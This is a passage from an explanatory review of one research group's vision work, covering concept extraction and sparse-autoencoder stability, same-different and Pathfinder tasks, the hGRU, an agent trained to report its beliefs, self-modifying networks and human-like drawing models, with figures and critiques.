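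| Sparse autoencoder | A small network calculates the amounts, and only a few can be above zero | Works on very large datasets |

Fel and colleagues compared the first three techniques on image networks. On a ResNet-50, principal component analysis had the lowest reconstruction error, at 0.54, followed by non-negative factorisation at 0.57 and k-means at 0.66. But principal component analysis was the least stable when they changed the images, with an instability score of 0.38, against 0.14 for non-negative factorisation and 0.08 for k-means. They chose non-negative factorisation as the best compromise between reconstruction error and stability.

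The framework also changed how Fel and colleagues ranked concepts. Measuring a concept's importance is the same task as making an attribution map, with concepts in place of pixels. They proved that four existing attribution methods give the best possible ranking at the network's second-to-last layer, by three measures of faithfulness. They replaced the Sobol index, which is not one of the four, with integrated gradients, which is.

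The worked example suggests why. At that layer, the class score is a weighted sum of the concepts. If the trunk lowered the score by 3 instead of raising it by 3, its Sobol share would still be 9/13, because squaring removes the minus sign. The trunk would still rank as the most important concept, even though removing it would raise the class score.

Scoring concepts for individual images also let researchers group a model's mistakes by their cause. For lemons, peel texture was the main concept in 90% of images, and it also led the model to label an orange as a lemon. When the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the model was right only 40% of the time.

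*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) later extended the framework to networks trained to use concepts chosen in advance. These networks also combine concepts in non-negative amounts, so the same geometry describes them too.

### Making sparse autoencoders more stable

Sparse autoencoders are popular because they can learn from hundreds of millions of activations. But in *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a serious weakness. Training the same autoencoder twice on the same data, with only the random starting point changed, can produce very different concepts.

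To measure this, they paired each concept from one run with its best match in another and averaged the similarity of the pairs, where 1 means identical directions. A standard autoencoder scored 0.54 on the vision model DINOv2. They interpret this to mean that about half of the concepts reappear in another run, although the same average could also mean that most concepts reappear in altered form. In both cases, a researcher who explains a model with one run might give a different explanation after another.

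Their remedy is an archetypal autoencoder, in which every concept in the dictionary has to be a weighted average of real activations. An ordinary autoencoder allows a concept to point in any direction, including one that no real image produces. Using all the activations would take too much computing, so the researchers first summarise them as 32,000 typical points. A relaxed version allows each concept to differ slightly from these averages.

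The relaxed version scored 0.93 for stability, and its reconstructions captured 89.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.5% for the standard version. Some of the stability is probably built in, because the published code starts the dictionary from the typical points instead of random directions. High stability also doesn't mean that the results are correct, since a method can repeat the same error every time.

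The other tests are therefore more convincing. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object got its own concept. On DINOv2, accuracy rose from 81% with the standard autoencoder to 94% with the relaxed archetypal one. Its concepts also more closely matched the directions that classifiers use to separate classes, except in some of the smaller dictionaries. The concepts it found in DINOv2 included one for the shadows of dogs and one that responded to barbers but not to their customers.

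Boutin co-authored this paper but Serre did not, so the idea had begun to develop outside Serre's projects. In the same month, Fel and others introduced universal sparse autoencoders, which learn one dictionary for several models at once. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation that lists the work among its publications, describes them as a way to find concepts that different models share.

### The shape of a model's concepts

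Fel and his Harvard colleagues then spent three months examining the concepts inside a leading vision model. Fel told Lang that the model's features resemble a Grassmannian frame, a set of directions spread as evenly as possible through a space. He compares them to electrons on a sphere, which push one another as far apart as they can, and calls the idea a precise claim that evidence could prove wrong.

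The archetypal paper reports a result that is hard to reconcile with such an even spread. For DINOv2, it gives the stable rank of each dictionary, which is roughly the number of directions that dominate the dictionary. If the concepts were spread evenly, this would be close to 768, the number of dimensions in the activations. It was 142 for the standard autoencoder and about 6 for the relaxed archetypal one. The lower figure may come from the rule that ties concepts to the data rather than from DINOv2 itself. If so, the shape researchers find depends heavily on their method, which makes claims about the model's own geometry difficult to test.

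Fel's larger aim is still to reduce the "glass box" to a short, readable description of its computation. He told Lang this may be possible because he and his colleagues have compressed large vision models into small recurrent blocks with little loss of performance. This result is encouraging, but even a small block of weights can be unreadable.

Fel was more cautious about short descriptions in his thesis, where he warned of a "dimensionality reduction disease", the habit of simplifying a network until the explanation leaves out more than it shows. He argues that CRAFT works because it expands the description. Lens, for example, has over 10,000 concepts, far more than the number of dimensions in the layer they come from. The two positions are compatible if a model uses many concepts but combines them by a simple procedure, which is roughly what he now hopes to find.

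### The case against concepts

One outside criticism is that concepts don't help people. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked users to find the features that biased a model trained on artificial images. Colin and colleagues report that users did no better with concepts or altered versions of the images than with no explanation. CRAFT's success with the huskies and wolves partly answers this criticism, because people in that test learned to predict a biased model, but its failure with the foxes supports it.

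A deeper objection is that a dictionary can describe a model's activations well without describing what the model uses. If a concept is part of the computation, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Fel and colleagues cite other researchers who found that such changes have only limited effects in sparse autoencoders, and that some of the concepts are too specific.

They reply that directions unrelated to real data may not engage any mechanism in the model, which is a reason to tie concepts to real activations. That is sensible, but their main benchmarks measure stability, agreement with a classifier and the recovery of known objects. A more direct answer would be to change the archetypal concepts inside a model and see whether its decisions change as expected.

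## Recurrent vision, self-modifying networks and one-shot drawing

CRAFT and its successors describe existing networks. Kim, Linsley, Chalvidal and Boutin more often started with a task that people or animals do easily and networks do badly, then looked for a network that could do it. One of the earliest such tasks was judging whether two shapes are the same.

### Same or different

In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018), Ricci, Kim and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on 23 visual puzzles from an existing test. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that sorts simple line drawings into two groups. Some rules concern position, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two, and the networks learned many of these well. They did worse on rules about whether shapes were identical. On the hardest puzzle, people find the rule after about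 six examples, but the best network performed close to chance after a million.

The puzzles also differ in other ways, so the researchers built a fairer test with two questions about the same set of images. Each image contains small random patterns of black and white squares. The first question is whether the patterns are side by side or one above the other, and the second is whether they match. The network always learned the position question quickly. On the matching question, training failed more often as the images grew, and with images more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the runs never got beyond chance. Larger patterns made no difference, even though there are far more possible large patterns than small ones.

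Ricci and colleagues think this shows how the networks were solving the task. A feedforward network can compare two parts of an image by giving one positive weights and the other negative weights, so that identical patterns cancel out. But it needs different weights for every arrangement of the two patterns, and a larger image allows many more arrangements. People probably avoid this problem by attending to one object at a time, which relies on feedback in the brain.

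Later work suggests that the training was at least partly to blame. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained the same kinds of network on ten versions of the task, each with a different type of shape. Ordinary training left them near chance on most versions. The researchers then used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that let a network learn each version from a few examples. With the same images, a six-layer network reached about 95% accuracy on most types of shape it had not seen in training. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that pretrained networks can also learn the relation and apply it to new objects.

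A network can therefore learn this task without feedback. The 2018 explanation may still be right for networks with ordinary training, because Gupta and colleagues varied the shapes but not the image size, which had caused the most trouble.

### Pathfinder and the horizontal gated recurrent unit

Pathfinder is a test of line tracing. In *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*, Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018) drew two curved, dashed paths and shorter distractor paths in each image. Two circles mark either the two ends of one path or one end of each path, and the network must determine whether a single path joins them. No small part of the image is enough to determine the answer. The researchers made a million images each for paths of 6, 9 and 14 dashes.

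Their solution was the horizontal gated recurrent unit, or hGRU, which they adapted from a model of the visual cortex. It is a single layer whose units influence their neighbours over several steps. Each unit responds to a feature at one place, such as a dash at a certain angle. Its input from the image, X, stays the same throughout, while its activity, H, changes with each update:

1. A gate, which is a number between 0 and 1, scales each unit's current activity. The unit then adds up the scaled activity around it, using learned weights, to get a total, C₁.
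2. The neighbours inhibit the unit, giving A = tanh(X − C₁(αH + μ)). The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. Because the formula multiplies C₁ by H, the same surroundings suppress an active unit more than a quiet one.
3. The unit applies the same neighbour weights to the inhibited activities around it, which gives a second total, C₂.
4. The neighbours excite the unit, giving B = tanh(κA + βC₂ + ωAC₂). The last term adds a boost when the unit and its neighbours are active together.
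5. A second gate, G, mixes the old activity with the new: H becomes η((1 − G)H + GB).

Training sets the Greek letters, the weights and the gates. Suppose a unit has X = 0.8, H = 0.5 and C₁ = 0.4, with α, κ, β, ω and η equal to 1 and μ and G equal to 0.5. Inhibition gives A = tanh(0.4), or 0.38. If the unit lies on a path and its neighbours supply C₂ = 0.6, then B is 0.84 and the unit's activity rises from 0.5 to 0.67. With no input from the neighbours, B is 0.36 and the activity falls to 0.43. Repeated updates can therefore strengthen a continuous line and weaken isolated dashes. The names "inhibition" and "excitation" come from the original brain model, but training can give either stage weights of the opposite sign.

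The hGRU approached perfect accuracy at all three path lengths. The feedforward networks that did as well were far larger:

| Network | Result on 14-dash paths | Parameters compared with the hGRU |
|---|---|---|
| hGRU, eight steps | Nearly perfect | 1× |
| Feedforward, one layer | Chance | About 1× |
| Feedforward, five layers | Only the version with the largest filters came close | Up to 10× |
| Fully convolutional network | Solved | 200× |
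| U-Net | Solved | Over 350× |
| SegNet | High accuracy | 400× |
| ResNet-152 | Solved | Nearly 1,000× |

The hGRU needed four steps for the shortest paths, six for the middle length and eight for the longest. People also take longer to trace longer curves. A standard gated recurrent unit did worse with the same number of steps, so the hGRU's pattern of connections mattered as well as its recurrence.

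The group then studied what different types of connections contribute. *Disentangling neural mechanisms for perceptual grouping* (2019) compared networks with and without sideways connections within a layer and feedback from later layers. Sideways connections helped on Pathfinder, while feedback helped on a new task with overlapping letters, where knowing the shape of a letter is useful. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) used the hGRU's activity over time to model human reaction times, which an ordinary feedforward network can't do because it makes only a single pass.

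### Pathfinder as a test for language-model architectures

Pathfinder became widely known through a different field. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2020) included it in *Long Range Arena*, a benchmark for models that process long sequences, mainly faster versions of the transformer. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and fed each one to the models as a single row of 1,024 pixels. A model therefore has to learn that the 33rd pixel lies directly below the first. A harder version, Path-X, uses 16,384 pixels.

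The best model scored 77% on Pathfinder, compared with 71% for an ordinary transformer. On Path-X, every model stayed at chance (50%).

S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), was the first model to solve Path-X, with a score of 88%. It keeps a running summary of the sequence and updates it at each pixel. Because the update is linear, a computer can also calculate all the steps at once as a convolution, and in that form S4 is not recurrent. Even in its recurrent form, S4 differs from the hGRU because it moves through the pixels one at a time, whereas the hGRU repeatedly updates the whole image.

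Transformers then reached similar scores without recurrence. In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) first trained a transformer to fill in hidden pixels in the benchmark's own training images, then trained it on the task itself. It scored 94.2% on Pathfinder and 93.0% on Path-X. By then, the published scores for S4 were 94.2% and 96.4%.

Some recurrent models still do badly on Pathfinder. *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports 58.4% for RWKV-v4, an earlier model that reads the pixels strictly in order, and 84.9% for a new recurrent network with the same restriction. *Naju* (July 2026), a paper on a new state-space model, also uses the benchmark.

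Recurrence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to solve Pathfinder. The 2018 paper had already shown that it isn't necessary, since four of its feedforward networks did well. The paper's stronger claim is that a recurrent layer with the right connections needs far fewer parameters. The benchmark results don't refute that claim, because they come from smaller, flattened images and don't include the hGRU.

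Line tracing is still hard for some general-purpose AI models. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models to list, in order, the coloured dots along a single spiral. As the turns of the spiral moved closer together, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 96.0% to 48.3%, while people's fell only from 100% to 98.6%. The models often jumped to the neighbouring turn.

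Newer models may do better, and the study did not test whether recurrence would help. But its results suggest that success on Pathfinder after special training is weak evidence that a model can follow lines in general.

### Kim's agent that reports its beliefs

By 2022, Kim was at DeepMind, working on explanation. Researchers often try to find out what an AI agent "believes" by training a decoder, a small network that translates the agent's internal memory into something readable. But the decoder may find a fact in the memory that the agent never uses. Concept dictionaries have the same weakness.

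Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, tried to make the agent depend on the decoder's messages. When each message is fed back to the agent, the agent can ignore it because its memory already holds the same information. So during training, the researchers sometimes replaced the agent's memory with its memory from the start of the episode but kept the current message, which the agent then had to use to recover what it had lost.

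They tested this in a simulated building with a duck in each of four outer rooms. Each duck has a made-up name, such as "dax", and the agent earns a reward for reaching the one it was told to find. The names have only a 10% chance of being shuffled between rounds, so remembering them helps the agent. The agent's message gives its estimate of which room each name is in.

The researchers tested whether the messages affected the agent's behavior by inserting one that gave a random room as the target's location and recording where the agent went next. With an ordinary decoder, the message had no effect, and feeding it back to the agent added very little. All three versions of the new training made the agent much more likely to go to the room in the message. The effect was weaker when the messages were sentences, and the version that trained the agent to rebuild its lost memory did not work reliably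 with them.

These tests also reset the agent's memory when they inserted a message. They show that an agent without its recent memories will act on the message, but an agent with its memory intact might still ignore it. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest resetting the memory to more recent points instead.

Kim is the main connection between this work and Brown. All three authors were at DeepMind, and the method comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The work is broadly about explanation, which Serre's group also studies, but it doesn't build on the hGRU or the same-or-different studies.

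### Chalvidal's self-modifying networks

Most neural networks' weights stop changing once training ends. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks* (Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen, 2022) introduces MetODS, a network whose weights keep changing while it acts. The design is inspired by the brain, where connections between neurons can strengthen or weaken within seconds.

At each moment, the network receives its visual input, its last action and the reward that followed, and turns them into a list of activations. It then alternates between two operations several times. The "read" operation passes the activations through the current weights to produce new activations. The "write" operation changes the weight between each pair of units in proportion to the product of their activations.

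For example, if two units have activations of 1 and 0.5 and their connection has a learned plasticity of 0.2, writing adds 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the weight between them. Other learned numbers set how much of the earlier weights and activations to keep. Ordinary training sets all these numbers in advance, so the network's rule for changing itself stays fixed during a task and only the weights in W change.

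In one test, an agent had 100 steps to find a hidden target in a random maze as many times as it could, seeing only a 3-by-3 patch around itself. It earned 10 points for each find and then restarted from a random place. MetODS averaged 86.5 points, about one find more per episode than the 77.7 points averaged by RL², an established method that stores what it learns in a recurrent network's activity. Scores had a spread of about 47 points for both methods, and the two found the target at least once almost equally often. The advantage is modest, although it persisted in larger mazes. It is unclear whether other groups have built on the method.

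### Boutin's drawing studies

*Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) introduced two scores for comparing models with people at drawing from a single example. Recognisability is the share of drawings identified correctly by a classifier that can learn a category from one example. Diversity measures how widely drawings of the same category are spread after another network converts them into lists of features.

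Recognisability and diversity need to be measured together, because a model can score perfectly on recognisability by copying the example, with no diversity, or score well on diversity by producing unrecognisable random scribbles. Human drawings provide the target for both scores.

In *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), Boutin and colleagues applied the scores to diffusion models, which create a picture by starting with random noise and gradually removing it. These came closer to people than earlier models did, but human drawings were still more original and easier to recognise. In an online experiment, people relied on fewer features, in smaller areas, than the models did.

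*Latent Representation Matters* (2024) closed most of the remaining gap. It used diffusion models that work on a compressed version of the image, and compared several ways of organising that version. Two produced nearly human-like drawings. One keeps drawings of the same category close to a typical example, and the other discourages different features from carrying the same information. However, networks score the drawings, so a good score doesn't guarantee that people would find them equally recognisable or varied.

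### Mixing two kinds of training

In their most recent study, Boutin and Serre return to the question of what makes a vision model human-like. Discriminative training teaches a model to label images, and generative training teaches it which images are likely to occur. Researchers have disagreed about which better accounts for human vision, but they usually compared models that also differed in size, design or training data.

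Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept those factors fixed within each comparison. They used a type of network whose outputs give both the probability of each label and a score for how plausible the image is. A number α sets the balance between the two kinds of training, from 0 for purely discriminative to 1 for purely generative. They trained networks at 11 settings and compared them with people in six ways:

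| Comparison with people | Best α |
|---|---|
| Parts of the image that matter, from ClickMe | 0.3 |
| Similarity of distorted image patches | About 0.5–0.6 |
| How glossy a surface looks | 0.5 |
| Errors on altered images | About 0.5–0.6 |
| Use of shape rather than texture | About 0.5–0.6 |
| Uncertainty about ambiguous images | 0.8 |

The best match was always at an intermediate setting. The gloss result also challenges an earlier study in which a generative model matched people better than a discriminative one. When both networks had the same architecture, the purely discriminative one did better than the purely generative one, and an even mix did better than either.

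Adding some generative training improved on purely discriminative training in all six comparisons. This is more informative than the poor results at α = 1, because a purely generative network never learns to label images and is bound to do badly in comparisons that depend on labels. Even the best mixes classified images by shape rather than texture only about 70% of the time, compared with 96% for people, and their errors were less human-like than those of large image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

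Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that the best α depends on how much a task relies on categories or on image details, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The training takes a lot of computation and is hard to keep stable, and they have yet to try it on newer architectures or compare the networks with brain recordings. They warn that a model that resembles people may reproduce human errors and biases, so human alignment doesn't guarantee that a model is safe or fair.
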